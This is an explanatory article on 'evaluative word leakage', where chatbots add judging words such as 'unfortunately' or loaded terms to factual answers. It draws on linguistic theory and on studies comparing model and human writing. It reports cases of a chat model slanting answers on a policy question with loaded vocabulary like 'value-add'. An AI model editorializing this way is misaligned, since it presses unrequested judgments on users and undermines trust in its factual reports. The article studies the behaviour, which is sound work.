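# Evaluative words in factual answers from language models

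## What evaluative word leakage is

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer factual questions using words that express a judgment about the facts. For example, a chatbot asked how Swiss voters decided on the 2016 proposal for a basic income could answer "About 77% of voters rejected it" or "Unfortunately, about 77% of voters rejected it." Both answers are equally accurate, but the second also presents the result as bad, which the user didn't ask about. A voter who opposed the proposal could accept the figure and still object to that judgment.

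Evaluative word leakage occurs when an answer meant to describe a fact includes a word that judges it, though nobody asked for a judgment. In the Swiss example, "unfortunately" is an evaluative adverb, which comments on a whole statement by calling the fact good, bad or surprising. The sentence's main claim is that voters rejected the proposal, but the adverb also implies that the rejection was bad.

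Linguists have studied evaluative language for decades without settling on a name for it. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, define it as the expression of a speaker's or writer's opinion and feelings, and list stance, modality, evidentiality, subjectivity, evaluation and appraisal among the labels in use. They study transcripts of TED talks, where the audience expects the speaker to have opinions. Leakage is narrower, because whether a word counts also depends on the question being answered. For example, "disappointing" is leakage in a report of last month's rainfall but appropriate in a film review.

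Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, use a similar term, "expression leakage", for the spread of emotional tone from an irrelevant part of a prompt into a model's output. In their experiments, a model completes the phrase "Her passion is" with and without the preceding sentence "I lost my keys on the way here", and the researchers check whether adding the sentence makes the completion more negative. Finding expression leakage therefore requires comparing outputs from two prompts, whereas evaluative word leakage is a property of a single answer and can occur even when the question has no emotional tone. The term "evaluative word leakage" also doesn't presuppose that the model has a feeling or opinion from which the word leaks.

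### What does not count

An evaluative word isn't leakage if the user asked for a judgement, as when a user asks "Is modern art good?" and the answer calls modern art wonderful. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) includes a rubric for telling such questions from factual ones. Under this rubric, a question is subjective if it invites a judgement of taste or value ("best", "should", "worth") without supplying criteria for settling it. For example, "Which smartphone is the best right now?" is subjective, and a question about the battery capacity of an iPhone 13 is factual.

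Some cases are less clear because a factual question can also reveal what the user wants. If a user writes "I was hoping the museum opens on Mondays, does it?", the answer "unfortunately not" responds to that wish. Strictly, this is still leakage, because the user didn't ask whether the closure was bad. But it's about the mildest kind, since anyone can tell that the closure is unfortunate for the user.

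An answer can also report somebody else's evaluation. "Supporters called the result a missed opportunity" is a factual claim about the supporters, and it is true or false depending on what they said. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which describes a system for sorting sentences into objective and subjective, follows the same principle. Under its instructions, any sentence with a direct quotation is objective, because only the article author's subjectivity is at issue. That rule is a bit too crude here, because an answer could quote a supporter and add its own "sadly" in the same sentence, and that "sadly" would count as leakage.

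Polite refusals are another separate case. In an experiment on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation, the AI company Arthur gives "Unfortunately, I cannot answer that question" as a typical example. Here "unfortunately" expresses regret at not helping, and there is no answer for it to judge. Anyone who counts the word with a search tool has to exclude refusals first, or the count will overstate how much a model editorializes if it refuses often.

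Markers of certainty are harder to distinguish from evaluative words by grammar. "Probably" and "unfortunately" can both open a sentence and comment on all of it. *Adverbs Revisited* (Lee and de Sá, 2025) classifies both kinds of word as "speaker-oriented" adverbs but paraphrases them differently. "Presumably, he missed the deadline" becomes "I presume that he missed the deadline", whereas "Unfortunately, the project failed" becomes "It is unfortunate that the project failed". Writers use "presumably" or "probably" to show how far to rely on a claim, which a factual answer often needs to do. A writer who adds "unfortunately" treats the claim as settled and judges what it describes to be bad.

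Research on stance, the ways a writer shows certainty, attitude or personal presence in a text, also separates certainty from attitude. In *Taking a stance*, Jiang and Hyland (2026) count hedges (which weaken a claim) and boosters (which strengthen it) as expressions of certainty, and use a separate category, attitude markers, for the writer's emotional response. Crosthwaite (2026) gives "unfortunately", "hopefully" and "surprisingly" as examples of attitude markers. By this classification, "Surprisingly, 77% of voters rejected it" is therefore leakage too, even though it takes no side on the proposal.

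### The forms these words take

Sentence adverbs are the easiest form to spot, but they still require some care. Lee and de Sá contrast "He danced stupidly", which describes the dancing, with "Stupidly, he danced", which evaluates the decision to dance and leaves open how well he danced. Similarly, "sadly" describes the smile in "she smiled sadly" but usually evaluates the event in "sadly, she resigned". Two trained annotators who applied the full classification to 229 items reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so people can draw these distinctions fairly consistently. Standard language-processing resources mostly don't mark them. The Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labelled text that many parsers depend on, gives "quickly", "probably" and "fortunately" the same tag.

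Adjectives usually judge one part of a statement, as in "a remarkable 77% of voters" or "a disappointing turnout". Imamovic and colleagues sort evaluations by what they concern, with separate categories for feelings ("happy", "scared"), for people's behaviour and character ("unfair", "brave") and for things, performances and phenomena ("boring", "excellent"). Their 24 student annotators, who trained over a semester, did not reach high agreement when applying these categories to whole sentences. None of the students was a native English speaker, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the result still suggests that counts of evaluative language shouldn't be treated as exact.

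Loaded nouns and verbs build a judgement into the description. In a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the author recounts discussing a regulation on mental-health coverage with Claude, Anthropic's chat model. Claude described a more restrictive rule as a "value-add", and had used "hollow out" in an earlier answer. When the author objected, Claude gave a neutral version, saying that the provision extends parity obligations to small-group insurance plans that federal law exempts. It also listed similar vocabulary from writing about health insurance, where mandates are "protections", the lack of one is a "gap" and repeal is "erosion". The author has a side in the argument over insurance mandates, but someone on the other side could agree that "value-add" leaves out the people who pay higher premiums for coverage they don't want.

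Some of these forms are harder to remove than others. An editor can delete "unfortunately", and usually "remarkable", without changing the rest of the sentence. Deleting "value-add" leaves the sentence incomplete, so the editor has to find a neutral description to replace it, and some subjects may have no neutral noun in general use.

### How a chat model comes to choose its words

A chat model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the question and the answer so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "About" has a probability of 0.60 at the start of an answer and "Unfortunately" has 0.05, roughly one answer in twenty will open with "Unfortunately". Explaining why a model uses evaluative words therefore means explaining what raised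 or lowered their probabilities.

Training sets these numbers, in stages. Developers begin by training a base model on an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text, with the sole task of predicting what comes next. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on turning base models into assistants, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush's name and then runs on into the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Instruction tuning comes next: the model goes on predicting tokens, but now on examples of questions with suitable answers. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through this stage and later ones, responds to the same words with two sentences, which give Bush's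 name and dates in office. (Neither output judges Bush or the presidency, so neither kind of model does this every time.)

Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate higher. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers use the choices to train a reward model. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain, a reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how preferable the response is. In the usual set-up, the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers fix the probability that a person prefers A:

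$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model by trial and score, then shifts the chat model towards high-scoring answers. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.)

The score applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether a single word such as "unfortunately" helped or hurt. If answers that contain the word tend to win, for whatever reason, training can make the word more likely. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. This stage accounts for a growing share of the computing power that goes into leading models, but checking only for correctness doesn't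 directly reward expressions of regret.

### Rival explanations and the available evidence

There are three main views of where evaluative words in factual answers come from. The copied-habit view is that models reproduce evaluative wording from their training text or the prompt. The rewarded-wording view is that preference training made such words more likely because answers containing them scored higher. The disposition view is that the words come from a stable tendency inside the model, which appears across wordings and settings and predicts its other behavior. All three could be partly true, and later training could easily have rewarded a habit the model copied from text.

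Whether evaluative words belong in factual answers is a separate dispute. Wikipedia's Manual of Style lists "unfortunately" and "tragically" under editorializing, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic instructs Claude to use neutral terminology. But many users expect some warmth from an assistant and may find a bare statement of terrible news cold.

No published study appears to have counted words like "unfortunately" in chatbots' answers to ordinary factual questions and compared the count with human answers to the same questions. The closest study is probably *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026). It gave a model summaries of statistical results, with prompts that ranged from neutral to openly slanted, and collected 480 reports. A second model judged whether each report got the data wrong, and whether it got the data right but used more positive or negative language than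 a neutral restatement would.

That last category is close to leakage, although it covers tone in general and not particular words. Under neutral prompts, the judge found it in 0–7% of reports, depending on the data. This figure may be unreliable because the judge did not apply the definitions strictly. For one combination of prompt and data, it marked 97% of reports as wrong about the data and 100% as shifted in tone only, two categories that should hardly overlap by definition. The rate could also be quite different for questions about wars or extinctions, which give much more occasion for words of regret than a table of regression coefficients does.

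The rest of the evidence is indirect, and some of it is fairly distant from factual answers. Jiang and Hyland found fewer attitude markers in argumentative essays by GPT-4 than in those by British students, but an argumentative essay is supposed to take a position. Two studies of models revising human drafts found the opposite pattern. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports more emotional vocabulary after revision, and *AI and Metadiscourse* reports more attitude markers. The kind of writing seems to matter a good deal, so applying any of these numbers to factual answers is risky. The sentence completions that Köprü and colleagues collected are relevant to the copied-habit view because they show tone passing from prompt to output. However, they came only from small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters), and the effect shrank as models within a family got larger.

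Evidence on the rewarded-wording view comes from Christian and colleagues, who had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores show how reward models treat positive and negative words, but the prompt asks for an evaluation, so none of the replies could count as leakage. Evidence on dispositions comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they identified emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, and showed that strengthening them changes what the model writes. They stress that this does not imply that the model feels emotion. The vector for "sad" makes words such as "grief" and "tears" more likely, but this does not show that it leads to evaluative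 words in factual answers, such as "unfortunately" in an answer about a Swiss referendum.

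## What a word like "unfortunately" commits a writer to

Someone who writes "Unfortunately, about 77% of voters rejected it" mainly claims that voters rejected it, but also takes on a side commitment that the rejection was unfortunate. A small change of wording can change which claim is the main one. *Speaker-Oriented Adverbs of the German -weise Sort* (Liu, 2009) compares three ways of reporting a win at pool. Someone who says "Luckily, Willie won" asserts the win and adds the luck as a comment. In "It is lucky that Willie won", the luck is the main claim. In "Willie won and this is lucky", the two claims have equal status.

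### Four tests

The simplest way to test what "unfortunately" commits a writer to is to deny the sentence it appears in. *Evaluative adverbs in questions* (Mayol and Castroviejo, 2013) gives a French example in which someone says that Paul unfortunately lost the election. The reply "No, it's not true" can only mean that Paul didn't lose. A listener who is delighted by the result can't say "That's false, I think it's very good news", and has to concede the fact first: "True, but I think it's very good news." Other side comments work the same way. In an example from *Varieties of conventional implicature* (McCready, 2010), someone who answers "That's false" to "That damn John came to the party last night" is denying that John came, not defending his character. A fact-checker will therefore pass the Swiss answer with or without "unfortunately", so a model could get a perfect score for accuracy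 while editorializing in every answer.

Conditionals show that the adverb isn't part of what follows "if". French speakers can say "If Paul is, unfortunately, late, his boss will be furious". Paul's lateness is enough to make the boss furious, whether or not anyone finds it unfortunate. That differs from "If it is unfortunate that Paul is late, his boss will be furious", which makes the fury depend on the judgement. (English and German speakers tend to find the version with the adverb less natural, but they understand it in the same way.)

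When a writer reports what someone else said, an evaluative word inside the report can express the writer's own judgement. Potts (2005), in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, quotes a writer to whom Motorola had promised a modem for testing. The company then "said that, amazingly, it had none to spare". Motorola presumably didn't call its own shortage amazing, so the comment is the writer's. Potts holds that such comments always belong to the speaker, though McCready mentions counterexamples that other linguists have raised for verbs such as "believe". In chatbot answers, it will often be unclear whose judgement the word expresses. If an answer includes "The minister said that, unfortunately, growth had slowed", a reader needs the minister's actual words to know who regretted the slowdown.

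The most intricate evidence comes from questions, and nearly all of it is from French. Suppose two friends cancel a party at the last minute and some guests don't hear in time. One friend can ask, in French, "Who unfortunately came?" Mayol and Castroviejo paraphrase this as a plain question about who came, plus the comment that whoever came, it was unfortunate that they did. If four people came to a party and the hosts dislike only Charles and David, "Charles and David" isn't the right answer to "Who unfortunately came?" "Probably", however, changes what the speaker is asking. If Anne and Betty probably came and the others certainly didn't, "Anne and Betty" is the right answer to "Who probably came?" Catalan is stricter than French and mostly allows "unfortunately" only when the speaker already leans towards an answer, as in "Isn't it true that Mary, unfortunately, had to go?" An experiment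 in Mayol and Castroviejo's longer article, *(Non)Integrated Evaluative Adverbs in Questions*, confirmed that speakers accept such questions.

Bonami argues in *French parenthetical adverbs in HPSG* that an adverb's special position and intonation are independent of its special meaning, so "rates unfortunately fell" carries the same side commitment as "Unfortunately, rates fell", even without the comma.

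Adjectives and nouns are less uniform. In one of Potts's examples, Chuck offers Edna one of his red vases, which he thinks are ugly. Edna likes them and tells her housemate, "Chuck said I could have one of his lovely vases!" Here "lovely" is Edna's side comment, but in another context it could be part of Chuck's offer and specify which vases he meant. Some nouns add a side comment and contribute to the main claim at once. McCready shows that a speaker who uses an ethnic slur asserts that a person belongs to a group and also expresses contempt for the group on the side. Loaded terms such as "value-add" for an insurance rule seem to be a milder case, which would explain why an editor can't delete them without losing part of the main claim.

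### Rival accounts of the side commitment

Potts classes evaluative adverbs as conventional implicatures, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for commitments that a speaker makes through the meaning of a word, separately from the main claim. Unlike a suggestion, such a commitment can't be withdrawn without contradiction. "Eddie has three bicycles" suggests that he has no more than three, but the speaker can add that he actually has ten. A writer who follows "Unfortunately, rates fell" with "and that isn't unfortunate" is being incoherent. Conventional implicatures also usually tell the reader something new, unlike presuppositions, which the writer treats as already agreed. Potts adds that cooperative speakers rarely use conventional implicatures for controversial claims. If that's right, readers may be less ready to challenge a contested judgement when it is expressed as an adverb.

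Olivier Bonami and Danièle Godard proposed a different analysis for French "malheureusement" in 2008. They call the judgement an ancillary commitment and give it a conditional form. As Mayol and Castroviejo explain it, the speaker's commitment is that if p is true, then p is unfortunate. An ordinary statement also asserts p, and the judgement follows:

$$p, \qquad p \rightarrow \text{unfortunate}(p), \qquad \therefore\ \text{unfortunate}(p)$$

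In a question or after "if", the speaker doesn't assert p, so only the conditional remains. This fits the cancelled party example well, since the friend who asks doesn't know who came. It also explains why the French for "Paul did not unfortunately come" sounds wrong, since the speaker denies that Paul came while adding a comment that matters only if he did.

Liu objects that the explanation is too narrow. In German, "Peter is always unbelievably ill" is unacceptable if "unbelievably" is meant as a comment on the whole statement, and so is the version with "never". The conditional analysis can explain why "never" causes trouble, but not why "always" does, since "always" denies nothing. Reversing the order to "Peter is unbelievably always ill" makes the sentence acceptable. Liu concludes that a speaker who uses such an adverb performs two speech acts, asserting p and expressing a feeling or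 evaluation about it. The expression depends on the assertion, so the adverb must apply to the complete claim, including "always". Liu infers that any use of the adverb presupposes that p is true.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the French data. A speaker can say "If Paul is, unfortunately, late, his boss will be furious" and then add "Thank God he'll probably not be late". Liu explains such conditionals by proposing that people who say "if" sometimes half-accept what follows, as if they had said "given that". But someone who expects Paul to be on time can't half-accept that he'll be late. So the conditional analysis seems to explain "if" and questions better, though Liu's account explains word order better.

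Accounts also differ on what happens when the main claim is false. Suppose a chatbot wrongly states, "Unfortunately, the museum closed in 2019." On Potts's account, the claim and the judgement are true or false independently, so there are four possible combinations. *The Undefinedness of Conventional Implicatures* argues for three, because if the museum never closed, there is no closure to be unfortunate and the judgement is neither true nor false. These differences hardly matter for counting leakage, because on every account a plain factual statement with a word like "unfortunately" conveys both p and a judgement of p. Most of the evidence is linguists' intuitions about invented sentences. An exception is an experiment that Liu cites, in which all 24 participants rejected the German for "The preschool has not fortunately a great playground" and accepted the same sentence without "not".

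The accounts have different implications for an author who has no feelings, such as weather software that inserts "Unfortunately" before any forecast of rain. On Potts's account, the commitment comes from the word's conventional meaning, so the software's lack of regret doesn't cancel it. Potts also assigns the commitment to a speaker, who here is most obviously the weather service. Bonami and Godard's conditional requires only some standard by which rain is bad. Liu's account is the most demanding because it involves expressing feelings or evaluations, but these can be somebody else's, so the software could express the disappointment of people planning picnics.

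Ding and Feng (2022), in *A neo-Gricean speaker-belief-based analysis of Chinese evaluatives*, analyze the Chinese equivalents in terms of what the speaker believes. On that approach, the question about a chatbot would be whether it has beliefs about what is good or bad, which is separate from whether it feels anything. Whichever account is right, the word is poor evidence of a feeling, since people often write "unfortunately" in rejection letters without being sorry.

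### Unfortunate for whom?

An event is usually unfortunate for somebody, and "unfortunately" doesn't specify who. Liu, in *Adverbs of Comment and Disagreement*, compares this gap to the one in "It is raining", where the listener has to work out the place from context. Similarly, if someone remarks that the Pink Panther is, sadly, a joke that doesn't survive translation, the listener has to work out who is sad about it. "Sadly for Steve Martin" would specify the person. Liu writes the completed judgement as $\text{sad}(p, c)$, where $c$ is the evaluation holder, who can be the writer, the reader, a person the sentence describes or some wider group.

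Liu rejects the reading of "unfortunately" as "unfortunate for someone or other" because it is too weak. That reading would also make disagreement very difficult, since anyone who objected would have to maintain that the event was bad for nobody. Liu also imagines a speaker in a war telling their own side about the enemy's heavy casualties. Using "unfortunately" would be outrageous, although the losses were plainly bad for the enemy. This suggests that when a writer doesn't say who an event was unfortunate for, readers assume that the writer shares the point of view of those it was unfortunate for. Naming them removes that implication. "Unfortunately for savers, interest rates fell" is close to a factual claim about who lost money, and a writer who is pleased about the fall could make it.

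Leaving the holder out can also create apparent disagreements. If one person calls something sad, thinking of Steve Martin, and another replies "OK, but this is not sad", thinking of audiences, both could be right because their claims are about different people. A writer who names the holders can give opposite judgements in one sentence, as in Liu's example "Fortunately for them, unfortunately for us, it was a good choice."

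Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what happened to interest rates last month, and it answers, "Unfortunately, interest rates fell." If the user has said that they have a variable-rate mortgage, the fall will probably reduce their payments. The judgement is then wrong for this reader, who might reply, "Yes, but that's good for me." If the user has mentioned living off savings, the same answer makes sense as sympathy, because deposits will earn less. (Someone with both savings and a mortgage could gain or lose overall, so even a fairly detailed prompt may not settle the matter.)

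If a chatbot knows nothing about the user and says that interest rates have "unfortunately" fallen, the reader can't tell for whom the fall was bad. The answer could mean savers, banks or the whole country, perhaps because rates fell in response to a recession. A borrower may conclude that the chatbot favors savers. With some facts, "unfortunately" can mean "bad for anyone", and hardly any reader would object to "Unfortunately, the earthquake killed 300 people". That meaning doesn't fit well with interest rates, elections and referendums, where the same result helps some people and harms others.

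An analyst also has to identify what the adverb evaluates, which may be only part of the sentence. Liu gives the German headline "Road accident with fortunately only mild injuries", where "fortunately" applies to the mildness of the injuries, not to the accident. Similarly, a writer who says "Unfortunately, interest rates fell only slightly" regrets that the fall was small, so now the borrower has reason to agree. A program that relied on "unfortunately" appearing next to "interest rates fell" would infer that the writer preferred higher rates, when the writer wanted lower ones.

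### Four readings of the same word

Even when it is clear whose evaluation "unfortunately" expresses, the word can serve several purposes in an answer. Replacing it with a more explicit phrase helps to tell them apart.

| Reading | Example | Substitute for "unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's own judgement | "Unfortunately, voters rejected the proposal." | "I think it is a bad thing that" |
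| Sympathy with the reader | "Unfortunately, your passport expired in May." | "I'm sorry to tell you that" |
| A report of someone else's view | "Campaigners spent two years on the bill. Unfortunately, it failed." | "To the campaigners' disappointment," |
| A near-synonym of "however" | "The library lends laptops. Unfortunately, it closes on Sundays." | "However," |

A substitution succeeds if the reader gets the same information and the same idea of who holds the judgement. More than one may succeed for a sentence, so some need a further check. To check for a reported view, the analyst can add "which was probably for the best". If the text remains coherent, the regret belonged to the campaigners, and if the writer now seems to be changing their mind, it was the writer's own. The result is uncertain in the campaigners example because the second sentence doesn't attribute the disappointment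 to them. An answer that is meant to report a view should say whose view it is.

Reading "unfortunately" as "however" requires something earlier in the text to contrast with. "However" fits almost anywhere there is such a contrast, so being able to substitute it doesn't show that the judgement has disappeared. Substituting "fortunately" is a better test. If "unfortunately" only marked a contrast, the change would make little difference, but "The library lends laptops. Fortunately, it closes on Sundays" is baffling. The original therefore keeps some negative judgement, though it is weak and mostly about the inconvenience to people who want a laptop on a Sunday.

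These readings affect the count, because sympathy is a mild case of leakage and a properly attributed report isn't leakage at all. Uses of "unfortunately" that mean something close to "however" should probably be counted separately, since they could be common in practical answers and reveal little about a model's opinions. Nobody appears to have measured how consistently annotators can apply these substitutions. The low agreement among Imamovic and colleagues' trained students suggests that a study would need at least two annotators and a rule for unclear cases.

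### Attitude in appraisal theory

The categories those students used come from appraisal theory, a framework for describing how writers express approval and disapproval, which the linguists J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White set out in 2005. Its three parts are attitude (the evaluation itself), engagement (how a writer deals with other possible views) and graduation (how strongly the writer puts things). Attitude concerns leakage most directly, and it divides into affect (emotions), judgement (evaluations of people and their behaviour) and appreciation (evaluations of things). For a cut in interest rates, "savers are miserable" is affect, "the central bank was reckless" is judgement and "it was a poor policy" is appreciation.

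Evaluative adverbs fall into different ones of these categories. "Sadly" names an emotion and fits affect, while "foolishly, the bank cut rates" criticises the bank and fits judgement. "Unfortunately" is harder to place because it neither names an emotion nor blames anyone. Appreciation of the event seems the closest match, but an annotator who reads the word as sympathy would have good reason to choose affect. Stance researchers avoid the problem by counting all of these adverbs as attitude markers, but this treats criticism of a person and regret about an event as the same thing.

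Appraisal theory also separates evaluation that a writer states openly from evaluation that the choice of facts implies. Compare "Interest rates fell, and pensioners lost part of their income" with "Interest rates fell, and young families paid less for their homes". Both could be true of the same month, but they may leave readers with opposite views of the rate cut. The denial test doesn't help here because neither sentence has an evaluative word to separate from the main claim. The writer of the first can also disown the implication without contradiction, as the speaker could with Eddie's bicycles, by adding that the cut was right all the same.

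Evaluative word leakage does not include evaluation implied by the choice of facts, but this can influence a reader more than an evaluative word does. An answer that opens with "unfortunately" and then explains the effects on both savers and borrowers may leave the reader better informed than a neutrally worded answer that mentions only savers.

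## How often models use evaluative words compared with people

Most comparisons of model and human writing start from a list of evaluative words, because a computer can easily count words like "unfortunately", while evaluation that a writer implies through the choice of facts is hard to count. The results are mixed. For factual answers there are only rough estimates, and none comes with a matching figure for people.

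### Counting with a word list

Studies often start with a list of 140 stance markers that the linguist Ken Hyland drew from academic writing in 2005. Jiang and Hyland searched the essays in their study for these markers with AntConc, a program that displays each hit with the words around it. They read every hit to decide whether it expressed stance. For example, "may" is a hedge in "this may be true" but not in "students may leave early", where it gives permission. Both researchers independently coded a 10% sample and agreed on 96% of it.

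Reading the matches helps remove false ones, but it can't find evaluative words that aren't on the list. If a list includes "unfortunately" but omits "sadly", the count will miss every use of "sadly".

Longer texts tend to contain more evaluative words, so researchers usually convert counts to rates per 1,000 words. GPT-4's essays had 122 attitude markers in 72,819 words, or 1.68 per 1,000, and the students' essays had 251 in 78,060 words, or 3.22 per 1,000. Jiang and Hyland used the log-likelihood test to check whether chance could explain a gap this large. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if both groups used these words at the same rate.

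Together, the two sets of essays contain 373 attitude markers in 150,879 words. GPT-4 wrote 48.3% of the words, so at equal rates it would have written about 180 of the markers, and the students would have written the other 193:

$$E_1 = 72{,}819 \times \frac{373}{150{,}879} \approx 180.0, \qquad E_2 \approx 193.0$$

The test statistic grows as the actual counts ($O_1$ and $O_2$) move away from the expected ones:

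$$LL = 2\left(O_1 \ln\frac{O_1}{E_1} + O_2 \ln\frac{O_2}{E_2}\right) = 2\left(122 \ln\frac{122}{180.0} + 251 \ln\frac{251}{193.0}\right) \approx 37.03$$

If the underlying rates were equal, a value above 3.8 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 37 would almost never occur. Because the statistic also depends on the amount of text, the rates are a better measure of the size of the difference, and GPT-4's rate was 48% lower.

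The test treats every word as an independent draw, but a student who likes "unfortunately" may use it three times in one essay. The 145 essays on each side therefore contain less independent evidence than 70,000-odd words suggests. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and user reports on repetitive model wording, recommends resampling whole tasks instead of individual sentences to address this kind of problem. The conclusion would probably hold for a value as high as 37, but might not for values just above 3.8.

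### What the essay counts contain

The students in Jiang and Hyland's study wrote on topics such as boxing, fox hunting and the lottery. For each topic, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was an expert in academic writing and asked for a batch of persuasive essays of about 500 words each.

Most of the attitude markers in these essays have little to do with leakage. "Essential", "even" and "important" make up 88 of GPT-4's 122. "Even" alone accounts for 99 of the students' 251, in phrases like "even when a nation is supposedly sovereign over itself". Without "even", GPT-4's rate is 1.26 per 1,000 words and the students' is 1.95, and the log-likelihood falls from 37 to 11. The difference is still clear, but a good part of the original result came from "even", which is hardly evaluative.

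The words closest to leakage are those that express luck, hope or surprise, such as "fortunate", "hopefully" and "shocking". By a rough count from the published word lists, GPT-4 used such words 12 times and the students 33 times. The students wrote "unfortunately" 10 times. GPT-4 never did, though it wrote "unfortunate" and "fortunate" once each. (GPT-4's listed words add up to its full total of 122, so the list doesn't omit rare words.) GPT-4 seems to have used none of the evaluative adverbs that Hyland's list covers. The only words ending in "-ly" among its attitude markers are "dramatically", used twice, and "correctly", used once, and both usually describe how something happened.

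At the students' rate, GPT-4 would have written "unfortunately" about nine times, so its count of zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may still use the word occasionally. If it used the word once every 24,000 words on average, a sample of this size would still contain no instances about 5% of the time. If a chatbot's answers averaged 100 words, the word would appear at that rate in about one answer in 240, and a regular user would notice it now and then.

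GPT-4 used less of every kind of stance marker, and the drop in attitude markers was the smallest:

| Type of marker | GPT-4, per 1,000 words | Students, per 1,000 words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("perhaps") | 7.46 | 21.25 | −65% |
| Boosters ("certainly") | 3.05 | 9.88 | −69% |
| Attitude markers ("unfortunately") | 1.68 | 3.22 | −48% |
| Self-mention ("I") | 0.08 | 3.20 | −97% |

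GPT-4 used about half as many attitude markers per page as the students, but these made up a larger share of its stance markers (13.66%, compared with 8.56% for the students) because its use of hedges and boosters was even further below theirs. The shares alone could therefore make GPT-4 seem like the more opinionated writer.

Students are also a questionable standard for comparison. Jiang and Hyland note that the students in their study used far more stance markers than appear in published research articles, and suggest inexperience as one reason. But GPT-4 also used fewer than appear in the research articles, so the students' heavy use can't explain the whole gap between them and GPT-4.

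Two other comparisons of academic writing also found fewer attitude markers in ChatGPT's text than in people's. *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 articles of each kind, but ChatGPT's often cited works that don't exist, so they were hardly equivalent to published research. *Rhetorical distinctions* (Jiang and Hyland, 2025), an earlier paper by the pair who studied the GPT-4 essays, compared ChatGPT's argumentative essays with British university students'. It adds little independent support because the comparison is so similar to the GPT-4 one.

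It is unclear what this implies for factual answers. A persuasive essay invites evaluation, so a model that uses evaluative words sparingly in one might use even fewer when asked for a population figure. But the prompt asked for the voice of an academic expert, and chatbots usually answer users in a more conversational tone, in which "unfortunately" is more natural. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

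### Adding evaluation to other people's drafts

Revision gives the opposite result. In *AI and Metadiscourse*, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) revised 240 texts by students learning English, about 85,000 words. Attitude markers increased and transitions (linking words such as "however" and "therefore") decreased, and these were the only significant changes. Hyland's full scheme has ten categories, and testing that many makes at least one false positive fairly likely, so the rise in attitude markers would be more convincing if it were replicated. If ChatGPT adds the same kinds of attitude markers that it uses in its own essays, many of them will be words like "essential" and "important".

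*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a larger effect with newer models. The researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku so they could compare the models' revisions with the students'. They measured emotional vocabulary with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, a list of English words labelled with the emotions and the positive or negative sentiment people associate with them.

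In the paper's detailed results, the models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. The introduction overstates these increases by describing the models as "roughly doubling" both positive and negative language, while another passage mentions only "slightly more" positive words. The percentages are more reliable than either description. They are large compared with the students' own revisions, which typically changed each emotion category by less than 5%. The models changed the emotional vocabulary even more when they didn't have the expert's comments.

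Some of the increase may come from the models shortening the text. The lexicon results give emotional words as a share of all words, and the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and determiners such as "the" by 25–50%, which carry no emotion. If a 100-word paragraph contains 10 emotional words and an edit shortens it to 80 words without removing any of them, their share rises by a quarter, from 10% to 12.5%, although the edit added no emotional words. Shortening probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the models also used 57–90% more adjectives, and many adjectives are evaluative.

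The lexicon also measures more than evaluation. An essay about self-driving cars has to discuss crashes and deaths, and words for these probably count as negative even in a plain statement of fact. A model that replaced "this happened a lot" with "these crashes happened often" could raise the negative score while making the sentence more precise.

In another experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without access to a model. This experiment used a different topic and different models from the revision experiment, so the results aren't directly comparable. But together they suggest that a text's vocabulary can become more emotional while its conclusions become less committed. A high count of evaluative words is therefore weak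 evidence that a model is pushing an opinion.

### Softening the tone of posts

Social media posts often have a strong emotional tone, so they show whether a model matches it. In *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12,200 tweets and 10,900 Reddit comments about climate change to four models from 2024 (Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku). For one task, they asked the model to continue the post as its author. For the other, they entered only the post and collected the reply. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then labelled the posts and the models' outputs with one of six emotions or as neutral.

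The models mostly softened negative posts, more so in replies than in continuations. When Gemma continued angry Reddit comments, 34% of the continuations were also angry. For each of the six emotions, more than half of its replies to Reddit comments were neutral. Replying to a bare post is close to what a chatbot does by default, so this is some evidence that models don't simply copy a user's tone in conversation. But there were exceptions, such as Gemma's replies to disgusted comments, about a fifth of which were angry.

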